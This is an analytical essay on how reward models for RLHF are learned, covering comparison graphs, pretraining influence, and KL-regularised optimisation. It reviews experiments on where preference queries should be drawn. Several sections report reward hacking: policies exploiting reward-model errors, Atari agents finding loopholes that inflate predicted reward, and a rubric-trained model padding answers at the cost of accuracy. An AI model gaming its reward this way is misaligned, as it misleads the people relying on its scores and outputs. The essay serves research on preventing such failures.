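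One comparison between the groups would connect the graph, but it might not determine the size of the gap. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) recounts Ford's 1957 theorem that a finite best estimate exists only if, however one splits the responses into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. If the correct answers win every comparison with wrong ones, the fitted gap grows without limit. The labels then show which group is better, but the size of the gap depends on a prior or penalty. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) suggests that analysing the groups separately would be more reasonable when the condition fails.

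Chat data consist largely of separate groups, because labellers usually compare responses to the same prompt. Gaps between prompts should do little harm, since a policy cannot swap the prompt it gets for an easier one. A gap between two kinds of response to the same prompt matters more, because training can move the policy from one kind to the other. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) describes a standard that fits this distinction, in which the data need only rule out rewards that would differ when used as intended. By that standard, an unknown weight on correctness is harmless as long as every policy trained on the reward model always answers correctly.

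Shared features can sometimes determine the difference in score between two responses that were never compared. This is possible because a reward model computes scores from features that appear in many responses, rather than fitting a separate score for each response. Li and Xu give the exact condition under which comparisons determine the feature weights, and show that it can hold even when the comparison graph is disconnected. In their example, one group has two items with features (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the other has two items with features (0, 1) and (1, 0). If labels put (1, 1) three points above (0, 0), the two weights add up to 3. If labels also put (1, 0) one point above (0, 1), the first weight is 1 more than the second, so the weights are 2 and 1. Item (1, 1) therefore scores 3 and item (1, 0) scores 2, although nobody has compared them.

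This works because both features vary within the groups. In the correctness example, c is always 1 in one group and always 0 in the other, so comparisons within the groups can't determine its weight, no matter how many there are. A dataset can therefore contain many bad answers without showing how much worse they are than good ones. The calculation also assumes that a feature has the same weight in both groups, much as the range restriction formula assumes that the slope is the same above and below the cut-off.

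### What pretraining may supply

These examples leave out pretraining, which can give a reward model a lot of information about which statements are true. *Llama 2* reports that Meta started its reward models from checkpoints of the chat model so that the reward model "knows" what the chat model knows, because a mismatch could lead the reward model to favour hallucinations.

Pretraining could help even if labellers never saw a wrong answer. Correct answers still differ in how careful their reasoning is and how well they use evidence. If the network represents these qualities with features that also separate correct answers from wrong ones, learning to prefer the more careful of two correct answers would also lower the scores of wrong ones. The counterargument requires correctness to share features with something that varies among the queried responses, or pretraining to give correctness a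 positive weight from the start. Representing correctness is not enough, because the reward model in the worked example has a perfect indicator of correctness and the labels still don't determine that indicator's weight.

There is some evidence that reward models generalise in this way. Bai and colleagues' reward model was 86% accurate on a separate evaluation of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, compared with a reported human average of 75%. However, it was confidently wrong on three items, all failures of honesty, and the worst was the question about presidential elections described earlier. These errors resemble the preference for style over correctness in the example, although Bai and colleagues' data did include inaccurate answers, and their crowdworkers did little fact-checking.

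In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined what reward models inherit from the language models they are built on. They had ten leading reward models score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma ranked words about relationships higher than models built on Meta's Llama did, and the Llama-based models ranked words about freedom and achievement higher. Earlier work by Christian and co-workers compared a Gemma-based and a Llama-based reward model that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The Gemma version scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama version favored variants of "Freedom".

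The pretrained models showed the same contrast in the probabilities they assigned to these words, before any preference training. Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from each base model, using identical data and settings, and found the difference "surprisingly durable" as they added data.

This supports the idea that pretraining determines what the comparisons leave open. But it did so differently in the two model families, so a developer cannot assume that the result matches what labellers would say. One-word opinions about the greatest thing ever have no correct answer, and language models probably agree more about arithmetic or geography than about love and freedom. The study shows that preference training does not erase the influence of pretraining, but not how often that influence would rank correct answers above wrong ones.

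### Policies that adapt to the score

Job applicants sometimes answer a personality questionnaire the way they think the employer wants, while existing staff have less reason to. A questionnaire that predicts performance among staff may therefore predict it less well among applicants, even if the two groups have the same underlying traits.

This problem is worse for reward models. An applicant usually takes a test once or twice and has to guess how the employer will score it. During training, a policy produces many responses and receives a score for each. The training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable whatever the reason for their scores, even if the policy has no intent to deceive.

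In the worked example with zero weight on correctness, replacing the correct, plain answer with the wrong, stylish one raises the proxy reward by 0.7 and lowers the true reward by 2.3. A correct answer with the same style would earn the same proxy reward, so the damage occurs when a stylish wrong answer is easier to produce than a stylish correct one, as it may be on a hard question.

Choosing among many responses can have a similar effect without further training. *Fixing the Broken Compass* (2025) studied reward models that pick the best of several sampled answers. As the number of samples grew, the reward model more often replaced a correct choice with a wrong one. The wrong answers with the highest scores tended to be rare, often appearing fewer than five times among the samples. The paper attributes this to reward models struggling with unfamiliar answers. An employer that interviews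 more people also has more chances to be misled, but it cannot generate new applicants until one scores well.

Bai and colleagues tested how far a policy adapts to a particular reward model. They split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy on one of them. Both reward models gave similar scores to the policy's responses until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the other, which suggests the policy was exploiting errors specific to that reward model.

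This method can miss errors that both reward models share. The two halves came from the same pool of comparisons, so anything missing from the pool was missing from both. If every answer in the pool had been correct, neither half would have contained information about how much weight to give correctness. Both reward models could then have given high scores to the same wrong answers.

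## Why query near the frontier at all?

A label can improve a policy only if it changes the scores of responses that training might make more or less common, so developers have good reason to concentrate their queries on those responses. They can tolerate a reward model that is wrong about most possible behaviour if it is right about the behaviour that training will favour. *Chasing the Tail* proves a formal version of this idea, and experiments with chat models and simulated robots support it.

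### How training weights each response

The theorem starts from the usual training objective, the proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference policy. At the best possible policy, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot raise this total, so a little extra probability must be worth the same on every response. For a response y, it is worth

proxy(y) − β × log(trained(y) / reference(y)) − β

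where trained(y) and reference(y) are the probabilities of y under the trained policy and the reference policy. Setting this expression to the same constant for every response and solving gives

trained(y) = reference(y) × exp(proxy(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(proxy/β) and rescales the results. The smaller β is, the more a given advantage in score counts.

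It follows that the trained policy's expected true reward is a weighted average over the reference policy's responses:

expected true reward = E[true × exp(proxy/β)] / E[exp(proxy/β)]

Here E means the average over responses drawn from the reference policy.

The theorem then adds two assumptions. First, true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 among the reference policy's responses to a prompt. This amounts to scoring responses by rank, so that a response with a quality of 0.8 is better than 80% of the others. Second, the proxy reward, u, is also spread evenly between 0 and 1, and all responses with the same proxy reward have the same true quality, q(u). The reward model can put responses in the wrong order, but it cannot bunch their scores together or stretch them out. The averages then become integrals from 0 to 1:

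expected quality = ∫ q(u) exp(u/β) du / ∫ exp(u/β) du

The lower integral equals β(exp(1/β) − 1) however the reward model ranks the responses. The KL divergence does not depend on the ranking either, only on the spread of proxy scores. For a given β, an accurate reward model and an inaccurate one therefore move the policy equally far from the reference, and any difference in quality comes entirely from q(u).

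At β = 0.1, the response with the highest proxy score gets about 22,000 times as much weight as the one with the lowest. Responses in the top tenth of proxy scores get 63% of the probability, and those in the bottom half get less than 1%. This is still fairly mild training, with a KL divergence of about 1.3. Drawing nine responses and keeping the one the reward model scores highest would give nearly the same divergence and average proxy score.

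*Chasing the Tail* concludes that overoptimization comes mainly from errors in the high-reward region, and that a reward model can guide training well if it ranks the best responses accurately. In its calculations, a reward model that ranks only the top 10% of responses correctly gives nearly optimal results once training has moved the policy a moderate distance. Ranking the top 40% correctly gives close to optimal results throughout. If this is right, labels that compare two mediocre responses do little to improve training.

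### Comparing great responses instead of good ones

The experiments in *Chasing the Tail* used rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria. A language model checks which criteria a response meets, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met. GPT-4.1 wrote an initial rubric for each prompt, then revised it after working out how two answers differed. The answers in "good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and those in "great" pairs came from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a small language model, using the resulting scores. GPT-4.1 then judged the trained model's answers against those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model.

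| Rubric used in training | Win rate, general prompts | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial rubric | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Revised with one good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Revised with one great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Revised with four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Revised with four great pairs from varied models | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

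Replacing a good pair with a great one added three or four points in each domain. Using four great pairs added more, but no run used four good pairs, so some of that gain may come from the number of revisions. In longer training runs on health and finance prompts, policies trained on the initial rubrics or on rubrics revised once improved at first and then quickly got worse. With four great and varied pairs, the decline came much later.

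The great pairs also improved accuracy mainly where, according to the theorem, it matters. On pairs of answers from Qwen3-8B, the rubrics agreed with the judge 42.2% of the time after revision with a good pair and 45.8% after revision with a great one. Concentrating on great answers did not visibly reduce accuracy on weaker ones. On pairs from the weaker base model, agreement was 67.9% with the good pair and 66.7% with the great one, but with 1,000 prompts a gap that small could easily be chance, and rubrics revised with four great pairs reached 68.9%.

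This is encouraging, but a rubric differs from a reward model fitted to comparisons. GPT-4.1 had already learned a lot about bad answers before it saw any pairs, and it could include that knowledge in the initial rubric. The accuracy test also always compared two answers from the same model, so it cannot show how often a rubric scored a weak model's poor answer above a strong model's excellent one.

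Strong answers from outside the policy were less useful for an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. When the researchers added 5,000 responses from other sources to 5,000 from the policy itself, the extra data did not help the reward model guide training. They note that other developers have succeeded with far more data, up to 20 million samples. With a limited budget, both the quality of the compared responses and whether the current policy could plausibly have produced them seem to matter.

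### Queries that match the current policy

Earlier research on simulated robots also suggested querying near the frontier. Many training methods choose clips for the labeller from a long record of the robot's past behaviour. Some choose pairs on which several reward models disagree, to learn more from each label. These methods often did little better than picking clips at random. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argued in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the chosen clips improved the reward model in states that the current policy no longer visited.

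Hu and colleagues first showed the benefit of querying near the current policy in a task where a point had to move across a plane to a goal, using only eight queries. Random and disagreement-based selection both tended to pick clips from outside the area where the current policy was moving. Choosing clips from the policy's most recent attempts led to much faster learning. The resulting reward model did not match the true reward, but it discouraged detours more strongly and so gave the policy better guidance.

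They then tested the idea on walking, running and object-handling tasks. The labeller was a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. For most tasks, their method drew queries from only the last 10 attempts. In 15 combinations of task and label budget, it averaged higher than both of the earlier methods in the main comparison. With 100 queries on a walking task, for example, it scored 803, compared with 611 and 389 for the other two and 949 for a policy trained directly on the true reward. Results varied a lot across the five runs behind each figure, and some of the gaps are well within that variation.

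The full method also reused each label many times and changed how the policy learned from past experience. But adding only the new way of choosing queries to one of the older methods still improved it considerably on three tasks. When Hu and colleagues drew 20% or 50% of the queries from the robot's whole history instead of its recent attempts, performance fell. This is direct evidence that spreading queries more widely can make results worse. A small trial with 100 choices by real people also favoured querying recent behaviour.

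If the reward model's average error is at most ε in the situations that the current policy encounters, its errors can distort the estimate of that policy's long-run reward by at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that sets how much future rewards count. Errors elsewhere don't affect this bound, however large they are. But the bound applies only to the current policy, and training changes the policy. Accuracy around the current policy is therefore enough only if new labels keep arriving as the policy changes.

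Language models can benefit even more from queries that follow the policy. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model. They simulated the labeller with a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched the performance of conventional training with 200,000.

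The conventional method drew all its response pairs from the initial policy and fitted the reward model once. The new method updated both models after every batch of 64 prompts, and chose each pair as follows:

1. Sample 16 responses to the prompt from the current policy.
2. For every possible pair among them, use each of 100 small reward networks to predict the probability that the labeller will prefer the first response to the second.
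3. Query the pair for which these 100 predictions have the highest variance.

One prompt asked whether a comment about water intake was positive or negative. The rule selected the responses "positive" and "Neutral", which give different answers. The lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which give the same answer, so a label would have given the reward model almost no information.

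Disagreement between reward models was of little use in the robot experiments when the candidates came from the whole history of training. Asghari and colleagues found it useful when all the candidates came from the current policy. Although the tasks are very different, the results are consistent if disagreement is useful only among responses that the policy might give.

The tenfold saving comes only partly from the choice of pairs. The new method also kept its reward model up to date and made a small change to the training signal that stopped performance from collapsing partway through. A version with both features that picked pairs at random from the 16 responses did much better than conventional training, though not as well as the full method. The thousandfold saving that Asghari and colleagues project at one million labels is an extrapolation from fitted curves. The simulated labeller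 supplied both the training labels and the final evaluation, and its choices followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, which real people's choices may not. The evaluation measured how good the policy became, so it does not show how accurate the reward model was on responses the policy had stopped giving.

### Which differences in reward matter

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proposed choosing queries by how much they help to decide between policies. The most useful query by this measure is not always a comparison of the two responses that look best. The method first finds two policies that could each be the best and whose difference in expected total reward is most uncertain. It then chooses the query that should reveal the most about that difference. If every policy that could be the best visits some state equally often, learning the reward there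 can't help to choose between them, even if the reward model is very uncertain about it.

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows how a method can go wrong by comparing promising candidates only with each other. Suppose there are three possible responses. A has a true reward of 1, while B and C each have a true reward of 0. An existing algorithm called VPO favours responses that might be much better than a baseline, which in the simplest version of the example is A. If the first few queries miss A, B and C both look promising because nobody has compared them with it. The policy produces B and C, and the labeller compares them with each other. This doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how they compare with A, so the policy keeps producing B and C.

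This is the disconnected comparison graph discussed earlier, except that here the training method keeps it disconnected. Li and Yan prove that there is at least a 16% chance that the policy stays stuck for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards divided by β. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds.

Always comparing new responses with those from the original reference policy does not solve the problem, because if the reference policy's responses are very poor, the new response wins nearly every time and the labels can't be used to tell which of two new responses is better. Li and Yan instead propose comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. They prove that this makes the average shortfall per round shrink towards zero without the exponential delay. Their proof covers a single prompt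 with a fixed list of responses, and they report no experiments.

Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, work out how much a comparison teaches a reward model. If p is the probability that the labeller prefers the first response, the information from the label is proportional to

p(1 − p) × (difference between the responses)²

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information a comparison provides about the reward model's parameters is the product of two factors. The first is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one response is preferred to the other. It is 0.25 when the responses are equally good, about 0.10 when their true rewards differ by 2, and less than 0.01 when they differ by 5. The second factor grows with the difference in how strongly each response's score depends on the parameters. When the score is a weighted sum of features, this is the difference in features.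 The most informative pairs are therefore similar in quality but different in other ways.

This supports querying near the frontier up to a point. Once a policy is good, asking whether one of its answers beats an obviously terrible one mostly wastes a label. But under the formula, two equally bad responses can be as informative as two equally good ones. The formula also describes a reward model that is already close to the truth. One that wrongly scored a terrible answer above an excellent one could learn a great deal from a single label on that pair.

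Feng and colleagues derive a sampling method that draws half its pairs from the current policy. Each of the other pairs contains one response from a version of the policy pushed further from the reference policy and one from a version pulled back towards it. They tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with a reward model as the labeller and a training method that updates the policy directly from comparisons. The sampling method reached the competing methods' final reward with about 40% fewer labels. So a method designed to improve the policy as much as possible with each label still deliberately includes responses that the current policy would be less likely to give.

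### High proxy scores and high quality

The theorem is the strongest general argument for concentrating queries in the high-reward region. Because the exponential weight in its formula depends on u, the proxy reward, that region consists of the responses with high proxy scores, whether or not they are good.

We can use the formula to compare different kinds of error. The table gives the trained policy's expected quality at β = 0.1 and at β = 0.02, where optimisation is stronger. When a group of responses moves to the top of the ranking, its members keep their order and all the other responses move down.

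| Proxy ranking | Expected quality, β = 0.1 | Expected quality, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Order reversed within the worst tenth | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Order reversed within the top tenth | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Top tenth correct, order reversed among the rest | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| Worst hundredth moved to the top | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Worst tenth moved to the top | 0.37 | 0.09 |

Reversing the order of the top tenth of responses lowers quality by only about 0.01 at β = 0.1. The policy chooses the wrong responses from that group, but all of them are better than 90% of what the reference policy produces. Even with much stronger optimisation, quality stays above 0.9. Moving the worst tenth to the top lowers quality by more than 0.5, because 63% of the trained policy's responses then come from it. Moving just the worst hundredth to the top lowers quality more than reversing the top tenth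 does, and the loss grows as optimisation gets stronger.

*Chasing the Tail* also finds that a reward model's errors on the worst responses hardly matter, but in its example the reward model only reverses the order among those responses. They all stay at the bottom of the ranking, where training gives them almost no weight. The claim that a reward model can misjudge 90% of responses and still work well also depends on the misjudged responses getting almost no weight. In the table, reversing the lower 90% does little harm at β = 0.02 because those responses all remain below the top tenth. At β = 0.1 the harm is considerable, because the reversal puts some of the very worst responses just below the best.

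The theorem therefore concerns whatever the proxy scores highly, which may include poor responses. Ranking the best responses correctly is enough only if the reward model also scores the poor ones lower. A reward model can learn to rank excellent responses from comparisons among them, but those comparisons may not determine the gap between excellent and poor responses, as the earlier example with correct and stylish answers showed.

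The formula still holds when responses with the same proxy score differ in quality, if q(u) is the average true quality of all responses with proxy score u. In the same example, suppose again that the reward model gives no weight to correctness, that half of the reference policy's answers are correct, and that style is unrelated to correctness. At β = 0.1, training raises average style from 0.5 to 0.9 but leaves half the answers wrong. The average true reward rises from 2.0 to 2.4, while training on the true reward would have raised it to 3.9.

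Assuming that proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 rules out another kind of failure, in which one rare response gets most of the trained policy's probability. Under that assumption, training can make a response at most about ten times as likely when β = 0.1, so a one-in-a-million response stays rare even if the reward model scores it highest. Real reward models have no such limit, because their scores need not be spread this way. If that one response scored 3 while the rest stayed evenly spread between 0 and 1, it would get more than 99.9% of the trained policy's probability.

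*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) studied proxy rewards with a few extreme scores. Even with a KL penalty, the true reward first rose with the proxy reward and then fell. The experiment stretched the highest scores without reordering the responses, so a pairwise accuracy test would not have detected the change.

Training can also favour worse responses even when the scoring looks careful. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on medical questions with rubric scores. The model that checked the rubric criteria agreed with a panel of three leading models on about 92% of them. Judges from that panel using the rubrics preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but when they compared overall quality without the rubrics, they preferred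 the original model's answers on 78.4%.

On seven-point scales, the trained policy's answers had improved by 1.07 for completeness but fallen by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The judges were language models and may have marked answers down just for being long, but the number of incorrect claims also rose during training. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% to avoiding faults. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the policy gained points by adding material while the rubrics did little to penalise the errors that came with it, but they did not test this by changing the weights.

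Better answers may not be the best source of such penalties. *Chasing the Tail* classifies the changes that GPT-4.1 made to its health rubrics and reports that great pairs more often led the model to split complex criteria into parts or require stronger evidence. Good pairs accounted for 57% of the new penalties and prohibitions and 67% of the error corrections.

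## What happens when the training comparisons are concentrated?

Concentrated comparisons can produce a worse reward model even as the policy trained alongside it improves. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* reports evidence of this from an early experiment on one simulated robot, which remains the closest thing to a direct test. Later experiments with language models are much larger but change other things along with coverage.

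### A better collector and a worse reward model

HalfCheetah is a two-legged robot that learns to run. Its true reward at each step is its forward speed minus a penalty for effort. A program acted as the labeller, comparing two 50-step clips at a time and choosing between them with the probabilities that the Bradley-Terry model gives for their true rewards.

Each run used 2,000 comparisons spread over 50 rounds, and the current policy (the collector) supplied every clip. The researchers varied the collector's total training between settings, from 1 million to 8 million steps, or about 20,000 to 160,000 steps per round. Extra training changed which behaviour the labels covered, but the number of labels stayed the same.

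The researchers then ran a relearning test. They froze each reward model, trained new policies on it from random starting points, and measured each policy's true reward. Training used the same learning algorithm and settings as the collector. For each training budget, there were ten runs of reward learning and five new policies per run, or 50 in total. The five policies in each run shared a reward model, so the evidence is closer to ten independent trials than to 50.

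Collectors with more training earned more true reward. The new policies showed the opposite trend, and those trained on reward models from the longest runs did worst. A developer who judged the reward models by how much true reward their collectors earned would have picked the ones that produced the worst new policies.

The researchers also plotted the comparisons from one run at each extreme. The clips clustered at high true reward with 8 million steps but covered the range from bad to good much more evenly with 1 million.

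### Why the new policies did worse

The researchers suggest that the reward model overfits to the high-reward region when nearly all its comparisons come from there. Those comparisons cover little of the transition from low to high reward, so the model gives poor guidance to a policy that starts out moving at random. Early in training, the reward model has to rank one clumsy movement against another, and a dataset of fast runs contains few comparisons of that kind.

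This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not test it separately. The researchers reported the true reward of the new policies, not the reward model's pairwise accuracy on slow, medium and fast clips. They also did not vary only which clips from a single collector went to the labeller.

Noisy labels are a less likely explanation here than they would be for chat data. The labeller compared total reward over 50 steps, so an average difference of 0.1 per step adds up to 5. With that difference, the labeller prefers the better clip more than 99% of the time. Even among fast runs, most labels were probably correct unless the clips were almost equally good.

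Extrapolation should also have been easy in this task. The true reward is close to a weighted sum of the robot's observations and actions, and the weights are the same for slow and fast robots. A reward model limited to weighted sums could have learned those weights from fast runs alone, if speed and effort varied enough among the runs. The actual reward model was a neural network with two hidden layers, which could fit the fast runs well and still give almost any score to slow ones. The failure therefore came partly from the model's flexibility, and a more complicated true reward would make extrapolation harder.

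### Two grid worlds

The effect did not appear in a simpler task, in which a policy started in one corner of a 10-by-10 grid and earned a reward for reaching another corner. Training the collector more did not significantly reduce the performance of new policies, which did slightly better than their collectors.

The reward model seemed to get worse. The researchers measured its distance from the true reward with EPIC, a method that ignores differences of scale and certain other differences that cannot change which policy is best. The distance began to grow after about 400,000 steps of collector training, but the reward model did not mislead new policies. The researchers suggest that in such a small world the collector either finds the best policy for the current reward model in every round or explores too little for reward learning to work. That would make the gradual decline they saw in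 HalfCheetah unlikely here.

Another grid world showed how much the design of the reward model can matter. A gap two cells wide joined its inside and outside halves, and the policy earned reward for staying inside. Collectors mostly stayed inside, so the comparisons covered the outside poorly. With a single network as the reward model, some new policies did much better than their collectors, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. The network sometimes scored an outside cell higher than any inside cell, and the new policy went there.

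The researchers then fitted an ensemble of five networks, each to a different resampling of the comparisons, and averaged their scores. Across 20 runs, every new policy did at least as well as its collector. The ensemble had almost no effect on the collectors, so testing only the collectors would have missed the improvement.

Averaging helps when the networks make different errors. If five networks have independent errors of the same typical size, the error of their average is about 45% as large, and a cell that one network greatly overrates is unlikely to get the highest average score. This grid suited averaging unusually well because each cell was a separate input, so a network's score for an unvisited cell depended heavily on its random starting weights, which differed between networks. Five reward models built on the same pretrained language model would have much more in common, and averaging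 cannot remove an error that all five make.

### Other tests with frozen reward models

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) had already run the relearning test in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They froze the reward models from their most successful runs on nine video games and used them to train new agents from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though it had a finished reward model from the start. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where it found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the game score collapsed.

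Persistent failures of this kind occurred only with frozen reward models. When labelling continued during training, the labeller could mark a useless trick as bad as soon as the agent began to use it often. Ibarz and colleagues did not vary how concentrated the comparisons were, so their results show that a reward model that worked well for the original agent can fail when used to train a new one, but not why. The three games are also unusually hard to explore, and the original agents learned them with help from human demonstrations.

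Later papers have repeated the relearning test with mixed results, but unlike the HalfCheetah experiment, they did not vary the collector's training time. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) used frozen reward models to train new policies on two simulated walking tasks. With a two-legged walker, the new policies usually did slightly worse than policies trained together with the reward model, which the paper interprets as a sign of overfitting. With a four-legged robot, the new policies were sometimes better than the originals when the reward model had also learned how the robot moves.

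*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrected flawed reward functions with human-style feedback. New policies trained on the corrected versions were near-optimal in simulations of traffic control, blood glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In the glucose task, performance fell when the new policy trained for many more steps than the researchers had used during the repair. Whether a reward function passes a relearning test can therefore depend on how long the new policy trains.

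Data from random exploration can leave gaps too, as frontier data does. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) includes a baseline in which the researchers fitted a reward model for simulated robots to such data, froze it and let the policy continue training. On Ant, a four-legged robot, one run ended with a predicted return far above anything the robot could achieve, while its true performance collapsed. The other runs did not show this, and the effect on the average was not significant. The reward model had been trained mostly on poor behaviour and the policy moved away from it, as in the early failures that Christiano and colleagues reported.

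Most public robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations, because researchers discard failures or avoid collecting them. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) tested three general-purpose robot reward models on real robot videos that people had ranked. Accuracy was 72% to 77% for picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% for using tools. The models' scores kept rising while a robot knocked a lid into a bowl it had been told to avoid, or spilled nuts beside a plate.

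One of the three models had learned from successful demonstrations and artificial failures, which its developers made by altering recordings of the successes. Such failures may not resemble the mistakes a robot makes when it reacts to its own errors. When Tian and colleagues gave another of the models videos of real failures before having it score new videos, its rankings moved closer to people's and it made fewer serious false positives. This supports their case for collecting examples of bad behaviour. But it does not isolate the effect of concentration, because the improved model was a general language and vision model with no robot-specific training, and the tasks with low accuracy were also harder to judge.

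### Strong pairs and mixed pairs in chat data

The largest comparison of ways to choose pairs comes from work on chat models. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models answer the same set of about 60,000 prompts. They then built several datasets that differed only in which two answers to each prompt were compared. For most datasets, a large Qwen model scored answers from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the answer with the higher average counted as preferred.

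They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on each dataset and tested it on RewardBench 2. The starting model scored 0.290, and the last column below shows the improvement over that score.

| How the pair was chosen | Mean score, preferred | Mean score, rejected | Gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.52 | 3.56 | +0.278 |
| Two strong answers (DTS) | 4.86 | 4.58 | +0.224 |
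| Two strong answers (MaxMinLCB) | 4.86 | 4.68 | +0.230 |
| Strong with weak (DRTS) | 4.75 | 1.97 | +0.312 |
| Strong with weak (DeltaUCB) | 4.71 | 2.11 | +0.339 |
| Most uncertain outcome (InfoMax) | 3.67 | 3.16 | +0.297 |
| Same large and small model every time (DeltaQwen) | 4.55 | 2.92 | +0.100 |

All the rules except random choice and DeltaQwen use a provisional reward model that estimates the quality of each answer and the uncertainty of that estimate. DTS randomly draws a plausible score for every answer, picks the answer with the highest score, and repeats the draw to pick a second answer. DRTS also draws twice, but picks the highest-scoring answer from one draw and the lowest-scoring answer from the other. MaxMinLCB picks the answer with the best worst-case odds against every rival and pairs it with the rival against which its odds are worst. DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one answer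 has the highest optimistic estimate of its chance of beating the other.

DTS and MaxMinLCB come from research on finding the best option while making few bad choices. Both succeeded, and even the rejected answers in their datasets averaged more than 4.5 out of 5. But the reward models trained on those datasets scored about 0.05 below the one trained on random pairs, on a benchmark where Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.02 as meaningful.

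The deficit also appeared on other prompts. Both strong-pair rules did worse than random pairs on all four prompt sets tested, one of which merges two of the others, and by more than 0.02 in seven of the eight comparisons. The gap was largest on the biggest set, with 272,000 prompts, where random pairs gained 0.360 and the two strong-pair rules gained 0.243 and 0.264.

The advantage of pairing strong answers with weak ones is less certain. DRTS and DeltaUCB beat random pairs in seven of eight comparisons. But when Melikidze and colleagues repeated the two methods with five random seeds, the average gains were 0.277 and 0.282, almost the same as the 0.278 for random pairs in the main results. DeltaUCB's original gain was about five standard deviations above its five-seed average, so luck alone probably doesn't explain the gap. The repeats may have used different settings. For the main results,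 the researchers chose each active method's settings by its performance on the benchmark itself, an advantage that random selection did not have. DTS and MaxMinLCB had the same advantage and still did worse than random selection.

Melikidze and colleagues also trained policies with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a policy to fit comparisons without a separate reward model. One experiment used DRTS but varied which of the 30 models could supply answers. The average gain over four benchmarks was 0.112 with all 30 models, 0.090 with the five largest and five smallest together, and 0.073 with only the 15 smallest. It was lowest, at 0.017, with only the 15 largest, even though their answers were presumably the best.

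### Is it coverage or the size of the gap?

These results suggest that comparing only strong answers harms a reward model, but they don't show that missing coverage is the reason. Two strong answers are also close in quality, which could explain the harm too. The average gap between the preferred and rejected answers was 0.27 points for DTS and 0.18 for MaxMinLCB, compared with 0.96 for random pairs and more than 2.5 for the strong-weak methods.

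Random error in the judge's scores causes more wrong labels on close pairs, and it also limits measured accuracy on them. Suppose the error in each answer's score has a standard deviation of 0.5. The judge would then pick the better answer 61% of the time when the true gap is 0.2, 91% when it is 0.95, and nearly always when it is 2.7. If every pair in a dataset had a gap of 0.2, about two labels in five would be wrong, and the dataset would give a poor reward model however well it covered the range of quality.

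RewardBench 2 cannot separate the two explanations because it averages results over areas such as factuality, mathematics and safety, and does not group its questions by the quality of the answers. A reward model fitted to strong pairs could get the same overall score whether it was better than the others at ranking excellent answers and worse at rejecting poor ones, or worse at both. A test of coverage would need training sets with equal gaps between paired answers at different levels of quality, and test pairs of equal difficulty.

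InfoMax is the closest to such a comparison. It chooses the pair whose outcome the provisional reward model predicts with the least certainty. As a result, it chose smaller, older models that sometimes answer well and often fail. Its average gap was only 0.51, about half the gap for random pairs, yet its reward models did about as well as those fitted to random pairs when averaged over the four prompt sets. Fairly close pairs can therefore produce a good reward model if they include weaker answers. The InfoMax gap is still about twice that of the strong-pair methods, so this evidence favours coverage but is not conclusive.

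DeltaQwen shows that a wide gap between the compared answers does not ensure a good reward model. It always compares answers from two Qwen models, one with 32 billion parameters and one with 0.6 billion, and assumes that the larger model's answer is better. The average gap was 1.6 points, but the method produced the worst reward model on every prompt set. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety. A reward model can fit such data by learning to recognise the larger model's habits, which is of little use when other models wrote both answers. Some of the assumed labels must also be wrong.

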